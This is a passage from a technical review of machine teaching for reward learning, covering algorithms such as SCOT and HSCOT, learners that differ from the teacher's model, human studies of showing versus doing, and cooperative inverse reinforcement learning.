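| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.0 |

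The volume method did badly because it stopped too early. Random teaching easily beat it by using about twice as many pairs. Random teaching is also the better comparison for SCOT, since the two used about the same number of pairs. The learner chose wrong actions 10.1 percent of the time after random teaching and 0.7 percent after SCOT. The gain in reward was small, however, because random teaching had a policy loss of only 0.015, so most of the learner's wrong actions must have reduced its reward only slightly. Without pruning by linear programming, SCOT used almost four times as many pairs and did no better.

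Ties explain only part of the volume method's failures. In a separate test on 6-by-6 grids, Brown and Niekum avoided the zero-volume problem by using a teacher that always picked the same action in a given state. The volume method still gave too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features.

SCOT is useful as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions, even though a teacher that already has the weights could send them directly to a learning program. A teacher who knows the answer should need fewer examples than a learner who has to search for it. Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with three strategies for asking questions on 100 random 10-by-10 grids. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where the learner's policy might lose the most reward came close to SCOT. The benchmark is approximate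 because SCOT may not find the smallest set of demonstrations.

### Teaching with several environments and kinds of feedback

A single environment may not provide every constraint on the reward. If the delivery robot's map had no mud, no feedback on that map could teach a learner how bad mud is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two trajectories in a second environment differ in their features in a way that no combination of feature differences from the first environment can reproduce. Then some wrong reward fits all the feedback the first environment could provide, but not the feedback from the second.

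Their teacher can use four kinds of feedback. Besides giving demonstrations, it can compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory that the robot has taken, or press an emergency stop, which implies that staying put is better than carrying on. If the teacher makes no errors, each of these gives constraints of the form

w · ( Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected) ) ≥ 0

where Φ is the discounted sum of the features along a trajectory. SCOT's covering method therefore still applies.

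A demonstration establishes many such constraints, because the teacher passes up every other action along the way, while a single piece of any other kind of feedback establishes only one. Larian and colleagues tested each kind of feedback on one small grid, using from 1 to 20 random queries. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights at every number of queries, though by 15 the set left by comparisons was nearly as small. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest set, because they can also rank two bad trajectories, neither of which an optimal teacher would demonstrate. The proof of this result assumes that at least one of these rankings does not already follow from the other feedback. Such rankings don't affect the best policy in the original environment, but they may matter in a new one where the best trajectories are no longer possible.

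Larian and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first lists every constraint that the available feedback could establish in any of the training environments. It then greedily picks environments until their feedback could cover the whole list, and picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. The aim is to use as few environments as possible and, after that, as little feedback as possible.

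The experiments used 6-by-6 grid worlds and a set of mazes with lava. For each domain, Larian and colleagues generated 50 environments with the same reward weights and held out 10 of them for testing. They repeated the whole procedure with 10 random seeds. The baseline spread the same number of queries at random across the training environments. With HSCOT, the learner's average regret in the held-out grid worlds was zero for all four kinds of feedback, and in the lava mazes it was close to zero. Random teaching left some regret in every case. HSCOT also used fewer environments:

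| Feedback | Grid world, HSCOT | Grid world, random | Lava mazes, HSCOT | Lava mazes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Emergency stops were the weakest feedback in the mazes because each one constrains only the features along a single trajectory. In a set of maps in the paper's supplement, emergency stops left an average regret of 0.188 across the 50 mazes, while the other three kinds of feedback left none.

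HSCOT also covered every constraint on its list, but this is not separate evidence for the method, because the algorithm runs until the list is covered. The random baseline is also weak. The experiments do not include a teacher that picks feedback greedily from all the environments at once, so they cannot show how much choosing the environments first contributes. HSCOT removes duplicate constraints from its list but not redundant ones, so it may select more feedback than it needs, as SCOT did without pruning.

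A teacher who gives several kinds of feedback needs a learner that can combine them. *Mavrl* (2026) describes a learner that infers a single reward from several kinds of feedback together, and reports that it outperformed learners limited to one kind.

### What these methods assume about the teacher and learner

All these methods need a teacher who knows the true weights and how the environments work. HSCOT's teacher does not need to know the test environments, but the argument for expecting good results there depends on the test and training environments coming from the same distribution.

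The demonstrations must also be free of errors. If the delivery robot crosses the sand at junction 1 by mistake, a learner that assumes the choice was correct will conclude that 2r − s ≤ 0, which rules out the true weights. A minimal teaching set lacks the extra correct choices that might outweigh the mistake in a large random sample.

SCOT also assumes that the learner treats each demonstrated choice as a strict constraint. Brown and Niekum prove this for Bayesian IRL and two related methods, but only in the limit where β goes to infinity. A learner with β = 1 needs more evidence. Suppose it is deciding whether the grey cell's reward is −4 or −2, and treats the whole route as one choice. A teacher starting in the top right corner would go around the grey cell 79 percent of the time if the reward were −4 and 38 percent of the time if it were −2. If the learner initially considers both values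 equally likely, seeing the teacher go around once makes it only 67 percent sure of −4. Repeating the demonstration would make it more certain, but SCOT would stop after the first because a repeat covers no new constraint.

Finally, the teacher and learner must describe the world with the same features. If the learner cannot tell sand from mud, the two routes at junction 3 look identical to it, and the demonstration teaches it nothing about which one to avoid.

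## Teaching a learner who differs from the teacher's model

Some learners miss features that the teacher sees, like the one that cannot tell sand from mud. Others see the same features as the teacher but have other limits, or update their beliefs in ways the teacher does not know. Each kind of mismatch needs a different remedy.

### Features the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a learner's blind spot can cost. A matrix A turns the true features φ(s) into the features the learner sees, Aφ(s). A change v in the feature counts is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The teaching risk is the most reward that the true weights w\* give to an invisible change of length 1:

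ρ(A; w\*) = max w\* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

The weights w\* also have length 1, so the risk runs from 0, when the learner sees everything that affects the reward, to 1, when it sees nothing that does.

Suppose a grid has white, green and red cells with weights of 0, 0.6 and −0.8, and the learner cannot tell green from red. The only change the learner cannot see is swapping red cells for green ones, so v = (0, 1, −1)/√2 and the risk is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2, or 0.99. If green had a weight of −0.6 instead, the risk would be only 0.14, because confusing two similarly bad colours does little harm.

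If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts as far as it can see them, the gap between their true rewards is at most the risk times the distance between their full feature counts. Suppose green cells are worth 0.6 points each and red cells −0.8, but the learner can't tell the two colours apart. If the teacher visits five green cells, the learner may visit five red ones, so the teacher gains 3 points and the learner loses 4, a gap of 7. If green cells were worth −0.6 instead, the teacher would lose 3 points and the learner 4, a gap of 1.

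Another demonstration would only show the learner more coloured cells. Teaching it the feature "this cell is red" adds a row to A, which leaves no invisible change and lowers the risk to zero. Teaching a feature could mean pointing out something a person had overlooked or adding a sensor to a robot. A teacher who could teach any feature could teach the reward directly, so Haug and colleagues assume a fixed list of teachable features. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the feature that lowers the risk most.

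A teacher who cannot add to the learner's features may do better by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. In one example, a corridor has five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can recognise only the middle one. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step on average. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and alternating between the first two, which loses 0.75 per step. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst policy that looks the same to the learner loses only 0.25 per step.

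Haug and colleagues tested their algorithm in 100 simulated runs on 20-by-20 grids, with 70 teachable features. It consistently did better than picking features at random, and nearly as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature, which took far longer. The learner matched the teacher's exact feature counts in these runs, so extra demonstrations would not have helped. The risk is a cautious measure, because learners with a high risk often did well. This was especially true with γ close to 1, when reaching a good cell late reduces the reward only slightly and the learner needs to recognise only one good cell.

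### Learners with limits of their own

Some learners see what the teacher sees but cannot or will not act the same way. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a grid with stars worth 1 point and pluses worth 0.9, which reappear as soon as the agent collects them. An agent following the optimal policy goes to the nearest star and stays there, but the learner avoids green cells, some of which are next to the stars.

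Suppose the teacher collects ten stars and no pluses, while the learner can collect ten objects but at most one star. The learner looks for the feasible policy whose counts are closest to the teacher's. That policy collects one star and no pluses, because the teacher collected no pluses, and it earns 1 point. If the teacher had demonstrated one star and nine pluses, the learner could have copied this exactly and earned 9.1. A learner-aware teacher finds such a demonstration by solving

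maximise w\* · μ(π), over policies π that the learner's constraints allow

Tschiatschek and colleagues also used ten random 10-by-10 grids to simulate learners that could violate their preferences but incurred a penalty for doing so. They compared a learner-aware teacher, which took these preferences into account, with one that ignored them. A learner with no preferences earned about 8 points with either teacher. One that avoided cells on or next to green earned 7.20 with the learner-aware teacher and 0.01 with the other. As the learner's aversions grew, its score fell even with the learner-aware teacher. The learner with the most aversions earned 1.30 with that teacher and nothing with the other.

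A teacher who does not know the learner's constraints can discover them by watching how it responds. In the example with ten objects, the teacher first demonstrates ten stars, and the learner collects one. Since the learner always picks the closest feasible counts, the teacher can conclude that the learner cannot collect more than one star. The best remaining demonstration is one star and nine pluses. One of the paper's two adaptive algorithms works like this, ruling out some of the possible policies after each response. In simulation, both algorithms performed nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints from the start.

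### When the learner's current state is unknown

The adaptive teacher above still knows the rule by which the learner responds. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare an all-knowing teacher with a black-box teacher who does not know that rule. Their learner revises its weights after every demonstration:

new weights = old weights + η × (feature counts in the demonstration − the learner's own feature counts)

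If the learner's current policy crosses four grass cells, the demonstration crosses none, and the step size η is 0.1, the weight for grass falls by 0.4.

The all-knowing teacher knows the learner's update rule and current weights, and picks the demonstration that will bring those weights closest to a target that produces good behaviour. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted loss, so each tenfold cut in that loss adds about the same number. The proof assumes that the teacher can always find a demonstration that moves the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the learner's reward function can express good behaviour.

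The black-box teacher has to test the learner instead, by asking it to act from every starting state. It uses these tests to estimate the learner's policy, then demonstrates wherever the learner's reward differs most from the teacher's. In a simulated driving task with 40 roads, it asked for five test drives per road after every five demonstrations, or 40 test drives per demonstration. The learner could already avoid cars and stones and had to learn about grass, pedestrians and a restricted lane. The black-box teacher taught it much faster than random demonstrations did. On roads with the restricted lane, it also beat the all-knowing teacher, because it concentrated on the mistakes that lost the learner the most reward rather than on the learner's weights.

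That strategy failed when the learner could not represent the reward. In another version of the task, driving in the restricted lane was good unless police were present, an exception that a weighted sum of separate features cannot express. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating the same type of road without progress, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the learner had a richer reward function.

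Few human learners would put up with 40 tests per demonstration. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allow the teacher to see just one trajectory per round. Each round has three steps:

1. The teacher picks a starting state where its estimate of the learner could be most costly if wrong, and the learner acts from there.
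2. The teacher uses IRL on that trajectory to update its estimate of the learner's reward and policy.
3. The teacher gives the demonstration with the highest ratio between its probability under the teacher's policy and its probability under the learner's estimated policy.

The learner changes after every demonstration, so its old trajectories come from policies it no longer follows. When choosing the next starting state, the teacher therefore multiplies the weight of each past trajectory by 0.4 every round. When estimating the current policy, it starts from its previous estimate and uses only the latest trajectory. Zayanov and colleagues ran 16 simulations of a similar driving task and counted the average number of rounds needed to bring the learner's loss below three thresholds:

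| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard methods, with all past trajectories weighted equally | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Adapted IRL, with random starting states for tests | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Full adapted method | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The teacher that treated old trajectories as current needed more rounds than one that ignored the learner. Choosing good starting states for the tests helped most at the beginning and made little difference by the last threshold. Zayanov and colleagues left out SCOT because earlier work had found it no better than random demonstrations in this environment. A small set of demonstrations that is enough for a learner that remembers every constraint may not be enough for one that adjusts its weights slightly each time.

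### One lesson for several learners

When a teacher has several learners, a demonstration that helps one can mislead another. Suppose a bridge leads to a prize of 10 and a road leads to a prize of 6. Anna always crosses the bridge safely, but Ben falls off half the time and gets nothing. Anna should take the bridge, while Ben should take the road because the bridge is worth only 5 to him on average.

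If both learners see the teacher take the bridge, Ben will conclude that the bridge's prize is at least twice as large as the road's, because he assumes the teacher, like him, falls off half the time. He will then take the bridge himself. If they see the teacher take the road, Anna will conclude that the road has the larger prize. If the lesson leaves out this choice, neither of them will learn which way to go.

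*Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) proves that a shared lesson can work only if the learners have the same optimal policy under the target reward. If they do, a lesson that shows the right action in every state is enough. If the lesson skips some states, learners with different transition probabilities may reach different conclusions about those states. Different discount factors can also make a shared lesson impossible, because one learner may prefer a small reward now where another would wait for a larger one.

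Their algorithm calculates each learner's optimal policy, shows the whole class the choices that are optimal for everyone, and teaches the rest individually. They measured effort as the number of demonstrated choices divided by the number of states, counting a class demonstration once. In simulations with two learners, the algorithm taught both perfectly. On random MDPs, it reduced effort from 1.67 for individual teaching to 1.17. In a model of teaching people to brush their teeth, where one learner could not hold two objects at once, effort fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. In a model of addition, where one learner needed to write down the carried digit, effort did not fall. Giving both learners a lesson designed for one of them reduced the average reward in the toothbrushing task by 4 or 50 percent, depending on which learner the lesson was designed for.

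### Learners who report what they know

A learner can also correct the teacher's model of it directly. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies a robot with several teachers who do not see each other's lessons. A teacher shows the robot two arrangements of objects and marks the better one, which rules out some of the rewards the robot still considers possible.

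Ruling out half of these rewards provides one bit of information, and ruling out three quarters provides two. A robot that chooses its own questions can expect at most one bit from each, since it does not know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the answer can often provide more, but only if they have an accurate idea of what the robot has already learned. If the robot has since learned two bits from someone else, a pair that the teacher expects to provide two bits may provide none.

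Before a lesson, the robot can therefore make an understanding statement, which shows a pair of arrangements and marks the one it believes is better. Mirenzi and Admoni propose that the robot model what the teacher thinks the robot knows and pick the true statement that most corrects this, rather than summarise its own average belief.

The simulations used four teachers who took turns of two rounds each, with 50 trials per condition. Based on the fitted rates, the robot would need about 32 rounds to learn a 20-feature reward well by asking its own questions. It would need 16 with teachers who always knew its beliefs, 22 with teachers who saw only their own lessons, and 19 if it also made corrective statements. Summaries of its average belief gave no benefit with 20 or more features.

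In an online experiment, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, knife and cup around a plate. They alternated with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. Each participant gave eight lessons with no statements, eight with summaries and eight with corrective statements. Corrective statements brought the robot's final beliefs closer to the true reward than no statements did, by 0.30 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. The advantage over summaries was 0.24 standard deviations.

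Those final beliefs also reflect the simulated teacher's lessons, so a better measure of the participants' own teaching is how much regret their lessons removed. By that measure, corrective statements did better than no statements by 0.24 standard deviations, but better than summaries by only 0.07, which was not statistically significant. In other parts of the experiment, the robot chose its own questions, but the paper does not analyse them, so we don't know whether these human teachers did better than the robot's questions would have.

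### Robots that ask about a neglected feature

The learner can also have the wrong model of the teacher. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this uneven attention by giving each feature its own rationality parameter β. When β is near zero for a feature, the demonstrations contain almost no information about that feature's weight.

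Their method looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns from all the data together, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

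In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so this experiment did not test whether it could find that feature itself.

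New demonstrations raised the reward by 2.1 percent of the possible range when the robot had named the feature, but lowered it by 1.8 percent without guidance and by 1.6 percent when the robot had shown its behaviour. The improvement depended on the separate β values. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, those given after it named the feature lowered the reward by 1.7 percent. When it used the separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly because it gives the robot information about what the person was attending to. Participants did not find the task significantly easier when the robot named the feature, and only five of the 12 preferred that condition, the same number who preferred seeing the robot's behaviour.

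## How people behave when showing rather than doing

Cakmak and Lopes showed that human teachers rarely find the best demonstrations without advice. But people may still change their behaviour in useful ways when someone is trying to learn from them. In 2016, Ho and colleagues studied this by separating doing a task from showing it. Doing means acting for the task's own reward, while showing means acting so that an observer infers what that reward is. For example, someone who washes their hands quickly when cooking a chicken for dinner may wash them thoroughly when teaching a beginner, so that the beginner notices that raw chicken must not touch other food.

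### A formula for showing

The model starts with a person doing the task, who follows the noisy-rational rule. A literal learner assumes that a demonstration comes from someone simply doing the task. After seeing trajectory j, this learner uses Bayes' rule to form a belief in reward R, written Observing(R | j).

A pedagogic teacher chooses actions for what they tell the learner, and not only for the reward they earn. In this model, the teacher favours trajectories that would give a literal learner a high belief in the true reward:

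Showing(j | R) = Observing(R | j)^α / Σ Observing(R | j′)^α, summing over the candidate trajectories j′

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most convincing trajectory. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, at α = 1 the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the learner's belief, and as α goes to infinity the teacher always picks the most convincing one.

The formula for showing has no term for a trajectory's cost to the teacher. Costs matter only indirectly, because the literal learner expects people to avoid them. The model also excludes trajectories that exceed a maximum length and those that someone doing the task would be too unlikely to produce under any candidate reward.

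### Equal routes, unequal evidence

A proof in the paper's appendix uses a grid with two rows and three columns to show why a teacher might prefer one of two equally good routes. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its goal is either X, in the top left corner, or Y, in the top right. It can reach X in two steps by going left and then up, or up and then left. An agent heading for Y might also start by going up, but going left leads away from Y, so a teacher whose goal is X might go left first.

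Suppose the agent makes a best move 80 percent of the time, choosing evenly between ties, and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. Each of the two good first moves then has a probability of 45 percent, the right second move has 85 percent, and any particular wrong move has 5 percent. If the observer initially considers both goals equally likely, the routes to X compare as follows:

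| Route to X | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 38.25% | 0.25% | 99.4% |
| Up, then left | 38.25% | 2.25% | 94.4% |

The proof requires that someone who wants X is at least as likely to go left first as to go up first on the way there. It also requires that someone who wants Y is less likely to end up at X by going left first than by going up first. When both conditions hold, going left first is better evidence for X, so a teacher with any α above zero prefers it.

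The preference can be slight, because arriving at X by any route is strong evidence. At α = 1, the teacher in this example goes left first 49.7 percent of the time and up first 47.2 percent. At α = 20, it goes left first 73 percent of the time.

The condition about Y can fail for a noisily rational agent with a high β, although Ho and colleagues state that the conditions hold for noisily rational agents as well as for agents like this one. After going up, someone who wants Y is only one step away from it, so turning left into X is an especially serious mistake and therefore an especially rare one. The exception makes little practical difference, because when β is that high, either route would make the observer almost certain that the agent wants X.

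### Routes to a goal

For their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and excluded one because of missing data. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and expected a bonus that depended on how well the partner then did. Participants could approach one of the goals by going up and then right, or right and then up. Going right first also fitted the goal in the lower right corner, so the model favoured going up first.

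For two of the goals, the researchers counted how many times in three trials each person took the more informative route. The average was 1.82 times (61 percent) when showing and 1.05 times (35 percent) when doing. People in both groups took the informative route more often for one goal than for the other, with averages of 1.73 and 1.15, so the wish to communicate was not the only influence on their choice.

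The model predicted no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower right corner. Yet people who were showing swerved more on their way to it, changing direction more than once in an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for those who were doing. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerves were meant to signal a move "directly" towards the goal, because a zigzag is the closest path to a straight diagonal line on a grid without diagonal moves. If this is right, people may have imagined an observer who looks at the overall direction of a path, whereas the model's observer considers only how good each step is for each goal. Ho and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the experiment could not test it.

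### Safe and dangerous colours

Entering a goal already reveals it, so the second experiment used rewards that an efficient path could leave unclear. Participants crossed a grid to reach a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gave eight possible reward functions. If orange and purple are both safe but the shortest path crosses only orange, someone doing the task gives an observer little evidence about purple.

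Sixty people took part, and the analysis covered 58, 29 in each group. All of them knew which colours were safe. The showing group also believed that a partner would learn by watching them and then have to use that knowledge on a different grid.

| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
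| Revisits to the same tile | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles of different colours. The repetition helps a learner that expects mistakes, because one step onto an orange tile might be a slip, but three probably aren't.

Aimless wandering would also produce varied paths with many revisits. To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues fitted both models to the data, giving the model of doing whatever amount of randomness fitted best. It still explained the showing group's behaviour less well than the pedagogic model did, although it explained the doing group's behaviour better.

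The researchers also gave the demonstrations to an existing IRL algorithm, which searches for the feature weights that make the observed actions most probable. Although the algorithm is a literal learner, it came closer to the true weights when it learned from showing than from doing. It may have helped that the algorithm could not assign a positive weight to any tile except the goal. Otherwise, it might have inferred from someone lingering on orange tiles that orange earned points.

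The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps carried no penalty and people could make their detours on safe tiles. The experiment therefore could not show whether people would give up reward to teach.

### When showing has a price

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, revised the model so that a teacher weighs the task's reward against the observer's progress. If b is the observer's belief in the true reward before an action and b′ is the belief afterwards, the teacher maximises the discounted sum of

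R(s, a, s′) + κ(b′ − b)

where κ is how much the teacher cares about being understood. In the earlier example with actions left and right, where β is 2, repeated left actions raise the observer's belief in L from 50 percent to 88, 98 and then 99.8 percent. With κ = 20, these increases are worth 7.6, 2.0 and 0.3 points. If each action cost 1 point and there were no discounting, the teacher would go left twice and stop.

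Because this teacher plans one step at a time, the model can handle long loops and actions with uncertain results. Ho and colleagues fitted it to the data from the coloured-tile experiment. For seven of the eight reward functions, it explained the showing group's behaviour significantly better than a model with no motive to teach. This was true of only one reward function for the doing group.

In a later experiment, showing meant losing points. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, asked 80 people to cross a grid where they lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player two squares instead of one, which strong jumpers did 75 percent of the time and weak ones 25 percent. All the participants knew which kind of jumper they had, but 41 of them also had to show a partner which kind it was, and would win or lose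 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

Suppose a player on a green tile tries to jump over a red one. The player loses an average of 2.5 points in penalties per attempt if the jumper is strong and 7.5 if it is weak. An observer who considers the player's reasons would learn more from this jump than from one over harmless ground, because a player who knew that the jumper was weak would probably have avoided the risk. An observer who only counts how often jumps succeed would learn the same amount from either jump.

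People who were showing made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those who were doing, and the odds that a jump was risky were 2.7 times as high. A simulated teacher that expected observers only to count outcomes made extra jumps but did not take extra risks. The risky jumps are therefore the strongest evidence in these studies that people plan for an observer who infers intentions. They also suggest that people will accept some risk to themselves to teach, at least when they expect to be paid for the partner's success.

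The model's fit is weaker evidence because, in the jumper task, adding a teaching motive significantly improved the fit even for people who were only doing the task. The improvement was much larger for those who were showing.

### Imagined partners and real observers

The demonstrators never saw how a partner responded. In the coloured-tile task, the researchers paid each person in the showing group as if their partner had done as well as possible. The experiments therefore show what people think will help an observer, but not whether it does.

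Ho and colleagues showed all 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile task to new participants. Each person watched one demonstration and judged whether each colour was safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing rather than doing. An observer who would be right 80 percent of the time after watching someone doing the task would be right about 86 percent of the time after watching someone showing it.

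The researchers also told half of the observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them. This multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by only 1.14, which would raise accuracy from 80 to 82 percent. But it raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. Watching someone who was showing rather than doing raised confidence by about as much, 3.3 points.

In the jumper task, Ho and colleagues tested 320 observers. Their odds of identifying the jumpers correctly more than doubled when they watched someone who was showing rather than doing. Telling them about the demonstrator's intention made no detectable difference, perhaps because they had only two possibilities to choose between.

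### Exaggerated actions for infants and students

Parents also move differently when they demonstrate things to infants, a habit psychologists call motionese. Van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Motion tracking of parents’ infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions*, attached markers to the hands of 40 parents and recorded them demonstrating four new objects to their 14-month-olds and to two adults, one of whom pretended not to know how the objects worked. With infants, parents repeated demonstrations more often, held the objects closer and let the objects' effects last longer. But they made larger movements for only two of the four objects, and moved more slowly only for the objects that made sounds. Parents therefore exaggerate selectively when they use motionese.

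Expert pianists also exaggerate selectively when they teach. Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), in *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, asked 31 pianists to play a short exercise as if for an audience and as if for students. When teaching short, separate notes, the pianists lengthened the gaps between them from 128 to 134 milliseconds. When teaching loud and soft playing, they made the changes in loudness sharper but left the smoothness of the notes alone. The effects were small, and the students were imaginary. Still, the pattern is what a model based on the learner's inferences would predict, since the pianists exaggerated only the feature a student needs to notice.

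Being watched alone does not explain such changes. *Toward the markerless and automatic analysis of kinematic features* describes a study by Trujillo and colleagues in which participants all believed they were being watched as they performed everyday actions such as folding paper. Those who thought the observer wanted to learn from them lifted their hands higher and broke their actions into more separate movements.

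With infants, however, exaggeration may work by holding their attention, without helping them tell one goal from another. In *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* (2022), Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues showed 23 infants, aged about 15 months, videos of a figure stacking rings or cups, or putting balls in a bucket. The movements were all of normal size in some videos, all large in others, and an irregular mix of the two in the rest. A brain rhythm linked to attention was strongest for the irregular sequences, and the best predictor of its strength was how surprising each movement was. Infants who responded more strongly to these sequences were more likely to perform the actions successfully afterwards. The results suggest that large movements attract attention mainly when they are unexpected, though the group was small and the link with later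 performance is only a correlation.

*Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning* (Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on adults teaching infants and adults coordinating with each other. It reports that adults exaggerate their movements in both cases, but tend to vary them less from one attempt to the next when coordinating with each other. The exaggeration helps a partner tell which object someone is reaching for, and the consistency makes the signal easier to read. For teaching infants, the review finds that more variation helps. A large gesture towards an infant is therefore weak evidence for the pedagogic model, which explains exaggeration by what it lets an observer infer and does not include whether the observer is paying attention.

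## Teaching as a cooperative game between human and machine

Ho and colleagues had to give their pedagogic teacher a separate motive, κ, for being understood. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the teacher needs no such motive. A human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. A robot that knows the reward will earn more of it for both of them, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

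Formally, a CIRL game is an MDP with two players. It starts with a state and a reward parameter θ sampled from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, both players see the state s, choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ, see each other's action, and receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The best pair of policies has the highest expected discounted reward.

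Sharing the reward means that the robot tries to satisfy the human's desires, not that it copies them. If the human's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot tries to get coffee for the human, not for itself.

### Why the robot needs only its belief

Planning for two players who know different things is usually much harder than planning for one, because each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. But in a CIRL game, the human's only private information is θ, which never changes during the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state.

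The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. It doesn't know θ, so it gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ, and gives the robot one action. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ). For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each θ. If two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, the players face the same problem from then on. The robot can therefore discard its record of past actions once it has updated its belief.

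The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. With three actions for each player and three possible rewards, there are 3³ = 27 rules for the human and 3 actions for the robot, or 81 combinations at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through the human's rules. Once the robot has a plan for responding to each human action, a simple calculation gives the human's best action for each θ, so only the robot's 3 actions remain to search. In a cooking game of this size, their method cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. It also works for a human who follows the noisy-rational rule, whereas the original reduction assumes perfect choice.

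### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why a human might depart from expert behaviour. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

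An expert acting alone would earn 2θ from two paperclips, 2(1 − θ) from two staples, and 1 from one of each. One of each earns less than the better of the other two options except at θ = 0.5, where all three earn the same.

Suppose the robot expects this expert behaviour. It will read one of each as θ = 0.5, two staples as some θ below 0.5, and two paperclips as some θ above it. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot's best action is the one that would be best for the average θ in its belief. That gives the following totals:

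| Human makes | Robot's average θ | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Take a human who slightly prefers staples, so that θ is below 0.5. Making one of each instead of two staples loses 2(1 − θ) − 1 = 1 − 2θ at once. But the robot will then make 50 of each instead of 90 staples, which gains 50 − 90(1 − θ) = 90θ − 40. The exchange pays when

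90θ − 40 > 1 − 2θ

which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, a human who slightly prefers paperclips should make one of each when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for example, the human gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice.

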